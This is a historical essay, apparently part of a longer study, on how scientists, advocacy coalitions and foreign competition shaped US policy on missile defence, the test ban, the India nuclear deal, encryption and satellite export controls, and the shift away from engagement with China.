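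The Nixon administration looked for scientists to answer critics of its Safeguard missile defence system. Spinardi (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, found a White House memo that suggested more scientists who probably favoured the system, under the title "List of Scientists Who Have Unbiased Views on the ABM". Laird promised Fulbright the names of independent supporters, and Gore invited four people from Laird's list. One declined. The other three, including Edward Teller, often called the father of the hydrogen bomb, supported Safeguard but did not try to rebut the technical objections. Teller and the physicist Eugene Wigner wanted it as a first step towards the large defence that Nixon had just rejected.

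Experts publicly disputed other attempts to claim their support. Laird's deputy, David Packard, told senators that he had consulted Panofsky. Two days later Panofsky testified that they had talked for half an hour after meeting by chance at an airport, and that he thought the decision unwise. In 1970 Foster said a panel had found that the equipment would do what the Pentagon wanted. Goldberger and Drell, who had sat on the panel, wrote to Gore that it had reached no such conclusion. When a senator asked Drell whether his opposition reflected contempt for Soviet abilities, he said it reflected only contempt for Safeguard's capability.

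On August 6, 1969, the Senate split 50 to 50, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in favour of Safeguard. So the experts lost the vote, and they may have lost ground before it. In March a White House aide had estimated that the modified plan would fail by 58 votes to 42. Nixon then lobbied senators heavily, and his offer to build just two sites first made the plan easier to accept. (The March figure was only a private guess. Nixon, who was keen to show how much he had achieved, later said that the count before his television speech was 20 for, 46 against and the rest undecided.)

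Opponents did better in 1970, when the administration asked to expand Safeguard to more sites. The Armed Services Committee approved two sites for guarding missiles and refused four for defence against China. Even the smaller plan barely passed the Senate, after a White House aide showed wavering members a telegram in which Gerard Smith, the chief American arms negotiator, called expansion essential to the talks with Moscow. Smith had earlier asked the White House to keep the expansion at the research stage for a year.

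Officials privately shared many of the critics' doubts. Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, told the White House in April 1970 that Safeguard would meet its specifications but make very little military difference. One Army analysis estimated that the first two sites would save only 20 missiles from an all-out attack. In January 1971 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that the administration was justifying "a missile defense which won't work".

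### Why the treaty came about

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed in Moscow in May 1972, allowed each country two sites and 200 interceptors in all, far too few to protect a nation. The Senate approved it by 88 to 2 that August. A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site each, and in 1975 Congress voted to shut down the only American site as soon as it was operational. The treaty lasted until George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002.

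Experts were only part of the reason for the opposition to missile defence. There is a strong case that the suburban protests mattered too, because missile defence had caused little public argument for a decade and then became a national issue within weeks of the Chicago headlines. But the protests don't explain why opposition continued after Nixon moved the sites to remote plains.

*What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) puts more weight on Vietnam. Anger over the war was becoming a revolt against the military side of containment, and Safeguard was an early target. That explains why senators who had pushed for missile defence in 1966 were ready to challenge the Pentagon in 1969. Cost also mattered in 1965, when Johnson sided with McNamara against a $20 billion system partly because the war and his social programmes were already straining the budget. But high cost alone did not stop Safeguard,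 on which the government spent more than $30 billion in 2010 prices.

Nixon's aims are less clear. He later claimed that he had always wanted Safeguard as a bargaining chip, and Wiesner remembered him saying so in 1969. Spinardi doubts that this fully explains Nixon's actions, because Nixon kept pressing for a defence of the population, the part of the plan most likely to annoy Congress, and because Kissinger advised him in May 1969 that a complete ban was probably not in the American interest. Nixon seems to have wanted the system and settled for trading it away when the Senate made clear it would not pay for all of it. By late 1970 he also needed a diplomatic success. Laird told Congress that he had accepted the treaty's limits after failing for more than three years to get the full system approved.

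Limits on missile defences also required Soviet agreement. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected McNamara's argument that defences fuel the arms race, but within a few years Soviet negotiators were pressing for limits on them. Adler credits the spread of American ideas, partly through meetings between scientists from the two countries. Cameron offers the simpler explanation that the Soviets were worried about American missile defence technology. Both explanations may be true, but Soviet negotiators could want to stop a system more advanced than their own without accepting the Americans' theory.

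The experts' influence is clearest in which weapons the two governments limited. Opponents of the Vietnam War could have targeted many weapons, but the agreements restricted missile defence while leaving both countries free to put several warheads on each missile. Schelling complained in 1985 that arms control had neglected such technical changes. Missile defence had an obvious flaw, witnesses who could explain it, and sites near voters. Nixon also paired the agreements with plans for a new land-based missile, submarine missile and bomber, which helped to win over the Pentagon and conservatives. Many of the 88 senators who voted in favour had not accepted the arms controllers' theory.

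### The 1963 test ban

A few years earlier, the scientists had seen the effect of experts contradicting one another in public. In 1958 Eisenhower sent experts to Geneva to determine with Soviet scientists whether a nuclear test ban could be verified. They agreed that a worldwide network of monitoring stations could detect explosions down to about five kilotons, roughly a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

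Teller and his allies attacked that conclusion. New data from American underground tests showed weaker seismic signals than the experts had assumed. A physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Bethe, who supported a ban, checked the idea and conceded that it was right in principle. Nobody had yet hidden a test this way, but that didn't matter much, because the ban's supporters had claimed to know that cheating was detectable. Now they had to say how much cheating they would tolerate, which is a political judgement.

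The treaty that Kennedy signed in 1963 avoided the problem by allowing underground tests. Teller told the Senate that even this would endanger the country, partly because engineers could no longer test missile defence warheads in the air. The heads of the two weapons laboratories were divided. Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos supported the treaty, while Foster, who then ran Livermore, thought it a military disadvantage. With eminent physicists on both sides, senators could choose the expert whose view suited them. The historian Paul Rubinson argues that scientists who opposed the treaty weakened the profession's claim to neutral authority.

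The administration therefore relied heavily on military arguments. McNamara told senators that the ban could increase the American lead, because the United States was better at testing underground. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty in return for promises that included a vigorous underground testing programme. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 to 19, and the United States conducted most of its nuclear tests after it took effect. Cameron adds a diplomatic motive that had little to do with the scientists' case, since the ban also made it harder for West Germany to build a bomb, which Moscow badly wanted to prevent.

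Teller was also on the other side in 1969, but he did less damage because he and Wigner did not dispute the point about decoys. They argued that the country should start building defences anyway.

### The nuclear deal with India

In July 2005 George W. Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that the United States would sell India reactors and fuel for civilian power. This left experts to defend a policy against such sales that both parties had supported for decades. India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which all but five members promise not to build nuclear weapons, and in 1974 it had exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Congress responded in 1978 by barring nuclear sales to countries like India unless they opened all their nuclear sites to international inspectors, and the main supplier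 countries later adopted a similar rule.

Former officials and nonproliferation specialists organised quickly. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, coordinated letters to Congress, and Robert Einhorn, who had run nonproliferation policy at the State Department under Bill Clinton, testified about the deal's weaknesses. Their main technical point was that India was short of uranium, so if it could import fuel for its power stations, it could use more of its own uranium to make bombs. India planned to open 14 of its 22 reactors to inspectors and keep the other eight closed. The critics also warned that an exception for India would make it harder to refuse others.

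Supporters could defend the deal with little need to dispute the point about uranium. They said that India already had bombs and would keep them, that inspecting 14 reactors was better than inspecting a few, and that closer ties with India would help to balance China. Some experts agreed. Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the international inspection agency, endorsed the deal. Ashton Carter, whose study had helped Nunn and Lugar in 1991, criticised its nuclear terms but thought the strategic partnership was worth having.

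The deal's supporters also had more to offer members of Congress. The U.S.-India Business Council lobbied for it, hoping for large contracts, and Indian American groups raised money, met members and made clear that the vote mattered to them. Few voters cared as much about the inspection rules. The House approved the necessary change in the law by 359 to 68 in July 2006, and the Senate passed its version by 85 to 12 that November. In September 2008 the supplier countries made an exception for India after heavy American pressure, and within a month Congress gave final approval, by 298 to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate.

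The experts won some conditions. The administration had wanted the final agreement to take effect unless Congress voted to stop it, but Congress insisted on a vote of approval. It also limited the transfer of the most sensitive technology and required regular reports on India's conduct. Even with these conditions, the central rule of 1978 no longer applied to India. Few of the expected contracts followed. India passed a law in 2010 that exposed reactor suppliers to claims after an accident, and American companies had still not built a reactor there by 2025.

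### What made the difference

The advisers who met Johnson at the White House in 1967 lost despite having four advantages that would seem to help experts change policy. Six of the seven agreed, they spoke to the president in person, their technical argument was simple enough for laymen to follow, and the defence secretary had invited them because he wanted Johnson to hear it. They lost because Johnson worried more about Nixon than about building a system that didn't work. The later hearings and protests made Safeguard politically damaging for senators to support.

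Access to government also limited what experts could say. Serving members of the President's Science Advisory Committee opposed Safeguard almost unanimously in 1969, but the administration asked them to keep their views confidential. Former advisers were more useful to Congress because they knew as much and could share their views. Access still helped critics outside government, however. When the Seattle critics needed to know whether secret information contradicted them, a physicist with a clearance attended a classified briefing and told them, without giving details, that their arguments were right.

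Experts need to agree on the point in dispute, though they can disagree about other things, as the arms controllers' factions did. Experts on advanced AI still disagree about how likely the main danger is. The case for the policy must also depend on the point in dispute. Nixon justified Safeguard as a missile defence, so evidence that it would not stop missiles undermined his case. Bush did not justify the India deal as a way to limit India's bombs, so even if the specialists were right about the uranium, that did not give Congress a reason to vote no.

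## How alliances of unlike interests changed encryption and satellite export rules

The specialists who fought the India deal had few allies outside their own field, while its supporters had businesses and voters behind them. In two disputes over export controls, businesses sided with critics of the controls. The disputes concerned commercial satellites and encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Washington treated exports of both as weapons exports. It relaxed the encryption rules less than seven years after the dispute became public, but the satellite rule lasted fourteen years.

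Groups that lose money or freedom because of a security rule often accept it, because each has other priorities in Washington and none wants to be the only one that looks soft on defence. When a rule hurts several of them, they may form a cross-party coalition, an alliance of groups or legislators who want the same change for different reasons. Legislators of either party can then support the change for a reason that suits their own voters, and opponents have trouble calling the whole alliance naive about security.

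Such alliances are better at stopping a policy than at writing one. A software company, a civil liberties lawyer and a small-government conservative can all oppose a plan for the government to hold copies of everyone's encryption keys. If they have to write a privacy law together, the lawyer will want limits on what the company collects about its customers, the company will resist, and the conservative may not want a new regulator.

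In the theory that the political scientist Paul Sabatier developed from the late 1980s, an advocacy coalition is a set of officials, legislators, lobbyists, researchers and journalists who share beliefs about a policy and work together for a decade or more. Their general values almost never change, and their beliefs about the policy as a whole, such as whether the government should be able to read any message, rarely do. They will bargain over details, such as how long an exportable key may be. Sabatier would not have counted this alliance as an advocacy coalition, and his theory implies that groups that share only an interest would drift apart once they got what they wanted.

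Sabatier thought that major change usually needs an outside shock, a change in who governs, or a stalemate that both sides find damaging. Opposing coalitions can also learn from each other, but mainly in a forum prestigious enough that both have to take part and argue by professional standards. Such a forum played a part in the encryption dispute.

### Encryption as a munition

Until 1996 the State Department licensed encryption exports as munitions and generally approved only products with keys of 40 bits or fewer, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (1999). An eavesdropper trying to guess a 40-bit key faces about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and each extra bit doubles that number. One researcher estimated that a fairly cheap computer could find a 40-bit key in a few seconds but would need millions of years to find a 128-bit key.

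The export limit mattered little while soldiers, diplomats and banks were the main users of encryption. Then companies began to put encryption into web browsers and office software. The law did not restrict sales inside the United States, but a firm that didn't want to make two versions of a product had to sell Americans the weak one too.

In 1994 the State Department's export rules allowed an engineer, Philip Karn, to export a textbook with encryption code printed in it, but not a disk with the same code. Karn sued, and a federal judge in Washington ruled against him in 1996.

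### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a way to spread strong encryption without losing the ability to wiretap. The NSA had designed a telephone chip called Clipper. Each chip had its own key, and the government would split a copy of that key between two agencies. During a call, the phone would also send a short block of data that identified the chip. Investigators with legal authority to listen could read the block, collect both halves of the key and unscramble the call.

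Clipper was voluntary. The administration hoped that federal purchases would make it the standard, but few others wanted it. In a Time/CNN poll in early 1994, 80 percent of respondents opposed the chip once they had heard what it did. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone whose keys American officials held. That summer Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, the first company to sell Clipper phones, showed that users could evade government access. The chip checked the identifying block with a 16-bit number, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a machine could try random blocks until one passed, in under an hour on average. The user could then use the chip's strong encryption while sending a block that was useless to investigators.

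The administration dropped the chip but still wanted a trusted party to hold spare keys. In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build this "key recovery" into later ones. Critics replied that a promise about future products had no bearing on whether 56-bit products were safe to export. In September 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, went further and asked senators to require key recovery in products sold inside the United States. The administration did not adopt his proposal, as the Congressional Research Service noted, but the proposal gave civil libertarians and conservatives good reason to think that the export rules were a step towards controls at home.

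### The National Research Council's report

Congress had asked for an independent study after the Clipper announcement. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, appointed a sixteen-member committee to conduct it. The chairman, Kenneth Dam, had been Ronald Reagan's deputy secretary of state. The members included a former deputy director of the NSA, a former attorney general, and Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of modern cryptography and a long-standing critic of the NSA.

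*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Research Council, 1996) concluded that widespread private use of encryption was inevitable in the long run and that its advantages outweighed its disadvantages. Encryption would make some criminals and foreign governments harder to watch, but it would also protect companies from spies and help protect banks, power grids and air traffic control. Because there were security arguments on both sides, legislators could support looser rules without choosing privacy over safety.

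The committee recommended that the government relax export controls gradually without abolishing them, make 56-bit products easy to export, and allow exports of stronger products to approved buyers who agreed to give access to decrypted data on a lawful request. It said the remaining controls would "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adjust. It also advised against pushing schemes like Clipper, because nobody had run one on a large scale or shown that it would solve law enforcement's worst problems.

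Thirteen of the sixteen members had security clearances, and they agreed that the country could hold the debate without secret information. This weakened a standard argument for leaving the matter to the agencies but did not end its use. Three years later, Michael Oxley, an Ohio Republican, was still referring colleagues to a closed briefing by the FBI and the CIA, and the NSA's deputy director offered them another.

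### The House bill

Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, and Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, sponsored the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, which would have removed most of the export controls and banned compulsory key recovery. The House Commerce Committee passed an earlier version in September 1997, but it never reached the floor. Goodlatte reintroduced the bill in March 1999 with 204 cosponsors (Goodlatte, 1999, *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act*). They included the Republican leaders Richard Armey and Tom DeLay and the Democratic leaders Richard Gephardt and David Bonior, according to RCR Wireless' *Bill to Relax Export Restrictions Is Re-Introduced*. By May the bill had 252 sponsors, well over half of the House. The leaders of both parties now opposed the existing controls, so the controls no longer had a settled consensus behind them.

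The main lobbying group, Americans for Computer Privacy, brought together more than 100 companies and 40 trade associations with taxpayer, privacy, civil liberties and police organisations. Its director, Ed Gillespie, later chaired the Republican National Committee. Business groups borrowed the civil libertarians' language. The CCIA (1999), a computer industry association, praised the bill for establishing "the right of all Americans to use encryption".

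Not everyone believed the companies were sincere about privacy. The House Committee on Commerce's *The Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (1999) records a hearing in May at which Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wished the industry were as zealous about its customers' privacy when its own profits were at stake. He cited a survey in which only 9.5 percent of websites followed basic fair practices for personal data. Markey also proposed a technical centre to help the police cope with encryption. Americans for Computer Privacy supported the centre, but the coalition had no common position on website privacy.

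The bill's 252 sponsors could not guarantee that it would become law. Of the five committees that worked on it, three approved looser controls, while the Armed Services and Intelligence committees reported much more restrictive versions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Bill Clinton's aides were threatening a veto, and the sponsors fell short of the two-thirds needed to override one.

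The courts added to the pressure by showing officials that the government could lose. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had sued because the rules required a licence to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. On May 6, 1999, a federal appeals court in California ruled 2 to 1 that this was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. Billy Tauzin, the Louisiana Republican who chaired the hearing, told members that the court had struck down the export ban generally. He overstated the ruling, which concerned code as scientific expression, and the same court withdrew it that September to rehear the case. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, so the courts never settled whether the old rules were constitutional.

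### What the FBI and the NSA got in return

The Justice Department argued that a wiretap order is worthless if the intercepted call is unintelligible. It cited an international child pornography ring that had encrypted thousands of images and a hacker whose activity investigators could not fully trace.

The industry's favourite statistic was a security company's count of 656 encryption products made in 29 foreign countries, which seemed to show that the controls were pointless. Barbara McNamara, the NSA's deputy director, agreed that strong encryption was available abroad but said that few people used it, and that the NSA knew this because "that is our business". If American companies built it into ordinary software, she argued, foreign targets would get it without having to seek it out. This was a good argument that the product count did not refute, but it depended on strong encryption staying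 rare, which the growth of online shopping made less likely every year.

On September 16, 1999, the administration gave up most of the controls. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect that January, let companies sell encryption of any strength to private customers anywhere except in seven countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism. Exporters no longer had to promise key recovery. People could publish freely available source code online if they told the government where it was, which addressed much of Bernstein's complaint.

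The security agencies kept or gained several things:

- The government would review most products once before export.
- Companies would report where they had sold many of the stronger ones.
- Sales of non-retail products to foreign governments would still need a licence.
- Clinton sent Congress a bill that would give the FBI $80 million over four years for a centre to deal with encrypted evidence, and let prosecutors keep decryption methods secret.

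The reviews and reports helped the agencies learn what foreign targets were likely to use, and Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre said they would guide research into new tools. When a reporter asked why sales to governments still needed licences, Hamre replied, "Because we insisted on it." According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), Hamre also said the Pentagon had written the first draft of the new policy, partly because its own networks needed strong encryption. Officials have an obvious reason to describe a retreat as their own idea. Still, the SAFE Act would have removed the review and the reports, so the agencies had good reason to settle while they could keep both, much as Ford's officials did over wiretaps in 1976.

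McCullagh (1999), in *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change*, doubted that the bill alone explained the reversal, because senators could have blocked it and Clinton could have vetoed it. He also pointed to the clause on secret methods and to Gore, who was running for president and was in Silicon Valley around the time of the announcement. The bill probably mattered more than McCullagh suggested, because a veto would have set Gore against the leaders of both parties and an industry whose support he wanted.

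The coalition then split, much as Sabatier's theory would predict. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001) reported that the industry seemed satisfied, while privacy groups still worried about government surveillance. The ACLU's *Clinton Administration Relaxes Encryption Rules* noted that officials had dropped a plan for secret searches to obtain keys, and said the ACLU would fight over how the police could get keys from third parties. Congress never passed Clinton's bill.

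The change lasted. Two days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Senator Judd Gregg, a New Hampshire Republican, called for government access to all encrypted communications, but he dropped the idea within weeks. By then banks, shops and government departments depended on the products that the old rules had held back. The NSA did not give up its aim, however. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that it was spending about $250 million a year on a programme that included secretly persuading companies to weaken their products. The coalition had stopped a public rule but had not set up any way to check what the agency did in secret.

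### Why Congress made every satellite a weapon

The satellite rule began with two Chinese rocket failures. In January 1995 a rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Hughes exploded, and in February 1996 another carrying a Loral satellite crashed near its launch site and killed people on the ground. Insurers wanted to know what had gone wrong, and engineers from the two companies helped to find out. Some of their analysis reached Chinese officials without a licence. Satellite launch rockets have much in common with missiles, so this help may have made Chinese missiles more reliable.

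In 1996 the Clinton administration moved commercial satellites from the State Department's weapons list to the Commerce Department's looser list. When the New York Times reported the Loral affair in April 1998, Republicans pointed out that Loral's chairman was a leading donor to the Democrats. That June the House set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican. In October, before the committee had finished, Congress used the annual defence bill to return all satellites and their parts to the weapons list and end the president's power to remove them.

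Cox's committee published its report on May 25, 1999, the day of the hearing on the SAFE Act. Oxley called it "highly ironic" that members were considering looser encryption rules that day. Cox belonged to the subcommittee that held the hearing. Several scholars later disputed the committee's wider claims about Chinese spying, but Loral eventually agreed to pay $20 million to settle the government's charges, and Hughes's new owner, Boeing, agreed to pay $32 million. Satellite makers were poorly placed to lead a popular campaign against the law because their own conduct had prompted it.

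The law's burden was also hard to see because it fell on a few manufacturers, their suppliers and some university researchers. Foreign buyers of even trivial American parts had to ask Washington again before selling the finished satellite. Some European manufacturers responded by advertising "ITAR-free" satellites, meaning they contained nothing subject to the American weapons rules.

### The argument over lost sales

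Industry groups said the American share of the world commercial satellite market had fallen from well over half before the law to well under half several years later. The Aerospace Industries Association estimated the lost revenue at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009. Law360's *Loosening Satellite Export Controls* (2012) said the controls had "drastically eroded" the industry's share.

These figures are less reliable than they look. In many years operators worldwide ordered only about twenty large communications satellites, so two contracts could move a country's share by ten percentage points, and the choice of starting year changed the result a good deal. Orders also fell when the telecommunications boom collapsed around 2001, and European manufacturers were already getting stronger. In a Commerce Department survey, some firms said export controls had harmed them, but the Bureau of Industry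 and Security, which ran the survey, also reported that many respondents did not understand the rules. American firms very likely lost sales because of the controls, since some customers advertised for satellites without American parts, but nobody can say with much confidence how many.

### The 2012 risk assessment

In 2009 Congress asked the Defense and State Departments to assess the risk of taking satellites off the weapons list. Their *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) said that most communications satellites and less capable imaging satellites no longer belonged on the list. Other countries could supply similar satellites, so the strict rules gave no noticeable security benefit. The United States was the only spacefaring country that controlled all commercial satellites as munitions.

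The departments could also show how much effort the rule wasted. In 2011 the Pentagon reviewed 1,935 licence applications for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7 percent without conditions and rejected only 0.3 percent, about six applications. The 1998 law required American companies to pay for guarding a table in Russia after the satellite on it had been removed, but it did not require anyone to monitor American and Russian engineers discussing how to modify a Russian rocket engine.

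The departments recommended refusing licences for China and other embargoed countries. A European satellite with a single specially designed American connector would still need a licence to go to any of them, and officials would presumably refuse it. This let members of Congress vote for looser rules without voting for sales to Beijing. The defence act that Barack Obama signed in January 2013 returned the decision to the president and barred exports of the released items to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism. The administration issued new rules in May 2014, and most took effect that November.

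### Whether the coalition or foreign competition did the work

| | Encryption | Commercial satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid for the rule | Software firms, and anyone who used the weakened products | Satellite makers, parts suppliers, some researchers |
| How visible the cost was | High, because it affected ordinary software | Low, mostly paperwork and lost contracts |
| Official study | Outside experts, most with clearances (1996) | The Pentagon and the State Department (2012) |
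| Who could change the rule | The president | Only Congress |
| Time to change | Under 7 years from the Clipper announcement | 14 years to the new law, 16 to the new rules |

Foreign competition alone can't explain the timing. European companies were already building communications satellites in 1998, and Congress imposed the rule anyway. By 1997 hundreds of foreign encryption products were on sale, but the administration was still asking for key recovery. Foreign alternatives were also less complete than the industry said. In 2013 the State Department penalised the American company Aeroflex, whose unlicensed parts had ended up in satellites that a European manufacturer sold as ITAR-free.

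But the conclusions of both official studies depended on the existence of foreign suppliers. Without them, the Pentagon could not have said that the satellite rule brought no security benefit, and the National Research Council would have had less reason to call the spread of encryption inevitable. Foreign governments also drove some of the later changes. In January 2000 the administration promised to match any relaxation by the European Union, and that October a second Bureau of Export Administration rule loosened exports to EU members and eight other countries.

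The encryption controls would therefore probably have weakened in time even without the coalition. The coalition most likely sped up the change, and it played a larger part in defeating key recovery. Foreign competition gave Washington a reason to relax its export rules, but it did not stop Freeh from asking for key recovery in products that Americans used at home.

The encryption rules changed faster than the satellite rules, probably as much because of law as politics. The administration relaxed the encryption rules in 1996, 1998 and 2000 without a vote in Congress, while satellite makers needed a new statute to undo the old one. Their smaller coalition and the association of satellites with China also slowed them down, and two cases are too few to show how much each cause mattered.

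Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, offer an explanation in which coalitions matter less. They studied American policy on autonomous weapons and argue that governments loosen control when private firms drive rapid technical change and tighten it when rivalry with other states grows. The end of the encryption controls fits this argument well, and so does the satellite law of 1998, which followed a scare about China. The 2013 act fits only partly, because Congress loosened the rule while rivalry with China was growing. The change applied to allies and excluded China, and the same distinction appears in the controls on AI chips that began in 2022.

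## How the United States abandoned engagement with China

The AI chip controls came out of a larger change in American policy. For more than forty years after Richard Nixon's visit to Beijing in 1972, presidents of both parties pursued engagement, a mix of trade, diplomacy and exchanges meant to draw China into the international system and influence its behavior there. By 2018 the leaders of both parties had abandoned it. No attack on the United States forced the change, and engagement had already survived several shocks that looked more serious at the time.

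### Legro's two steps

In *Rethinking the World* (2005), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro tried to explain such reversals by starting from the expectations that a foreign policy idea creates. If a government follows the idea and gets bad results that the idea's supporters had said would not happen, the idea can collapse. If the government departs from the idea and things go badly, people tend to return to it. In 1917 Americans broke with their tradition of staying out of European wars, disliked the peace that followed and went back to the tradition. They kept to it in the 1930s, and the attack on Pearl Harbor discredited it.

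A policy can outlast the collapse of the consensus behind it, because people who agree that it has failed may disagree about what should replace it. In Legro's account, a new idea takes hold when most of the critics support a single replacement and its early results look good.

If this is right, there should be failures that changed little because the critics were divided. The killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989 is an example. George H. W. Bush suspended arms sales to China, but within weeks he secretly sent his national security adviser to Beijing to keep relations going. In March 1992 the House voted 357 to 61 to override Bush's veto of a bill that put conditions on China's trade status, but the Senate's vote of 60 to 38 fell short of the two-thirds needed. Bill Clinton imposed human rights conditions in 1993 and dropped them a year later, although China had not met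 them, because American companies and his own economic officials objected. Human rights groups, trade unions and defence hawks all thought engagement was failing, but they never agreed on an alternative.

### What engagement promised

Engagement peaked with the trade vote of 2000. Chinese goods already faced the same tariffs as goods from most countries, but Congress could revoke that treatment every year. The economists Justin Pierce and Peter Schott put the average tariff at about 4 percent with it and about 37 percent without it, so a company that moved production to China risked a large tariff increase. The 2000 law made the treatment permanent, which also let the United States benefit from the concessions China was making to join the World Trade Organization.

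In arguing for the law, Clinton said that China would cut its tariffs and open its markets, while the United States would only keep the terms it already offered. He said economic freedom would give Chinese people more control over their lives, and the internet would spread ideas that the Communist Party could not stop. He compared censoring the internet to nailing Jell-O to a wall. He also argued that China would be more likely to follow international rules if it had a stake in them. But he told an audience that March that membership did not guarantee that China would choose political reform, though it would force China to face that choice sooner.

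The House approved the law by 237 to 197 in May and the Senate by 83 to 15 in September. Both main presidential candidates that year, George W. Bush and Al Gore, supported it. But House Democrats voted against it by 138 to 73, mostly because the unions expected imports to eliminate jobs. Engagement was a settled consensus among leaders, agencies and most China specialists, though a large group dissented from the beginning.

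### How the doubts accumulated

Bush had called China a strategic competitor during the campaign. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, and China held the plane's 24 crew members for eleven days. A tougher policy seemed likely until the September 11 attacks, after which Washington turned to the Middle East and wanted Beijing's help against terrorism. The attacks, which also led to the Patriot Act, kept engagement going for most of another decade.

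Some of the promises came true. American goods exports to China rose from about $16 billion in 2000 to about $130 billion in 2017. But imports rose from about $100 billion to more than $500 billion, and economists including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor estimated that Chinese competition cost the United States between 2 and 2.4 million jobs from 1999 to 2011. The Communist Party censored the internet effectively. In 2015 Beijing published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan to replace foreign suppliers in advanced industries, and American officials blamed Chinese hackers for stealing the personnel records of about 21.5 million people. Xi Jinping said at the White House that September that China did not intend to militarise the islands it was building in the South China Sea, but China later put missiles on them.

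American companies also became less willing to defend engagement. In the 1990s they had lobbied harder for it than anyone. By the mid-2010s many were complaining that China made them hand over technology and then subsidised their competitors. Most still wanted to sell there, so they did not call for an end to engagement, but they no longer gave legislators an easy reason to vote for closer ties.

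### The people who changed and the people who were replaced

Officials can interpret the same facts about China differently. In *The End of Engagement* (2024), the sociologist David McCourt argues, from interviews with American specialists on China and Russia, that engagement ended partly because of a contest among the China specialists. Its supporters had built careers on knowing Chinese officials, travelling to China and running exchanges, and the policy made that knowledge valuable in Washington. Their rivals tended to come to the subject through defence, trade or intelligence work, and had less to lose if engagement ended.

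Donald Trump's election brought the rivals into government. Matthew Pottinger, a former Marine and journalist who had reported from China, ran Asia policy at the National Security Council. Robert Lighthizer, who had warned against China's admission to the World Trade Organization in the 1990s, became trade representative. Younger specialists could see which views now led to jobs. China also made the older kind of career, which depended on access to the country, harder by restricting visas and archives and, in December 2018, by detaining two Canadians, one of them a former diplomat working for a research group.

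This account fits the evidence from Korea, where career incentives protected a consensus. The same incentives can speed up a change once enough senior people have abandoned the old view. It is hard to say how much of the shift on China they caused, because specialists may have changed their minds when China's conduct changed. The published arguments suggest that both played a part.

### Strategy papers and the 2018 laws

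The National Security Strategy of December 2017 described China and Russia as revisionist powers, meaning states that want to change the international order. It said that American policy had assumed engagement with rivals would make them trustworthy partners, and concluded that "for the most part, this premise turned out to be false." The summary of the National Defense Strategy, released the next month, made competition between states a higher priority than terrorism. When Trump presented the security strategy, however, he spoke of building a great partnership with both countries.

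The papers gave the critics a common phrase, strategic competition. For unions it could mean tariffs, for the Pentagon it meant ships and missiles, and for human rights groups it could mean sanctions over the mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Companies could hope for tougher bargaining with China over technology. Legro's theory requires a single replacement, but strategic competition was one label for several policies, which helps to explain why it spread so quickly. The phrase also left open whether the United States wanted better terms from China or wanted to hold it back permanently.

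Congress turned part of the idea into law in August 2018, in the annual defence bill, which passed the House 359 to 54 and the Senate 87 to 10. It contained two measures that mattered for technology:

- The Export Control Reform Act gave the Commerce Department's controls on civilian goods with military uses a permanent legal basis. The previous law had expired in 2001, and presidents had kept the system running with emergency powers. The act also told the government to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that needed control. Commerce put AI on its first list of candidates that November.
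- The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act widened the powers of a committee, led by the Treasury, that reviews foreign investments for security risks. The committee had been able to act only on deals that might give a foreigner control of a business. It could now review smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

A separate version of the investment law had passed the House by 400 to 2. Early drafts of the law would also have let the committee review joint ventures abroad in which American firms shared technology. IBM and other companies objected, and Congress left such ventures to the export rules. Industry could still change the details, but few members wanted to be on record against the law's aim.

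### Whether engagement had failed

Two former officials from Barack Obama's administration, Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, published the most influential Democratic statement of the new view, *The China Reckoning*, in *Foreign Affairs* in early 2018. They argued that Washington had always had "an outsize sense of its ability to determine China's course". Trade had not brought political opening or a market economy of the kind Americans expected, and American military power had not dissuaded Beijing from trying to displace the United States in Asia. They wanted policy to begin from China as it was, with fewer hopes of changing it, but they did not call for isolating it. Under Joe Biden, Campbell ran Asia policy at the White House and Ratner at the Pentagon.

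Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, replied in the Washington Quarterly in 2019 that the critics had misdescribed the policy. Johnston argued that officials had mostly wanted to bring China into international institutions and influence its conduct abroad, and had rarely made democracy the main aim. By that standard the record was mixed, and good in places. China had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1996. A fair test would also compare engagement with what a harder policy would have produced, and nobody could show that isolating China would have made it freer or less aggressive.

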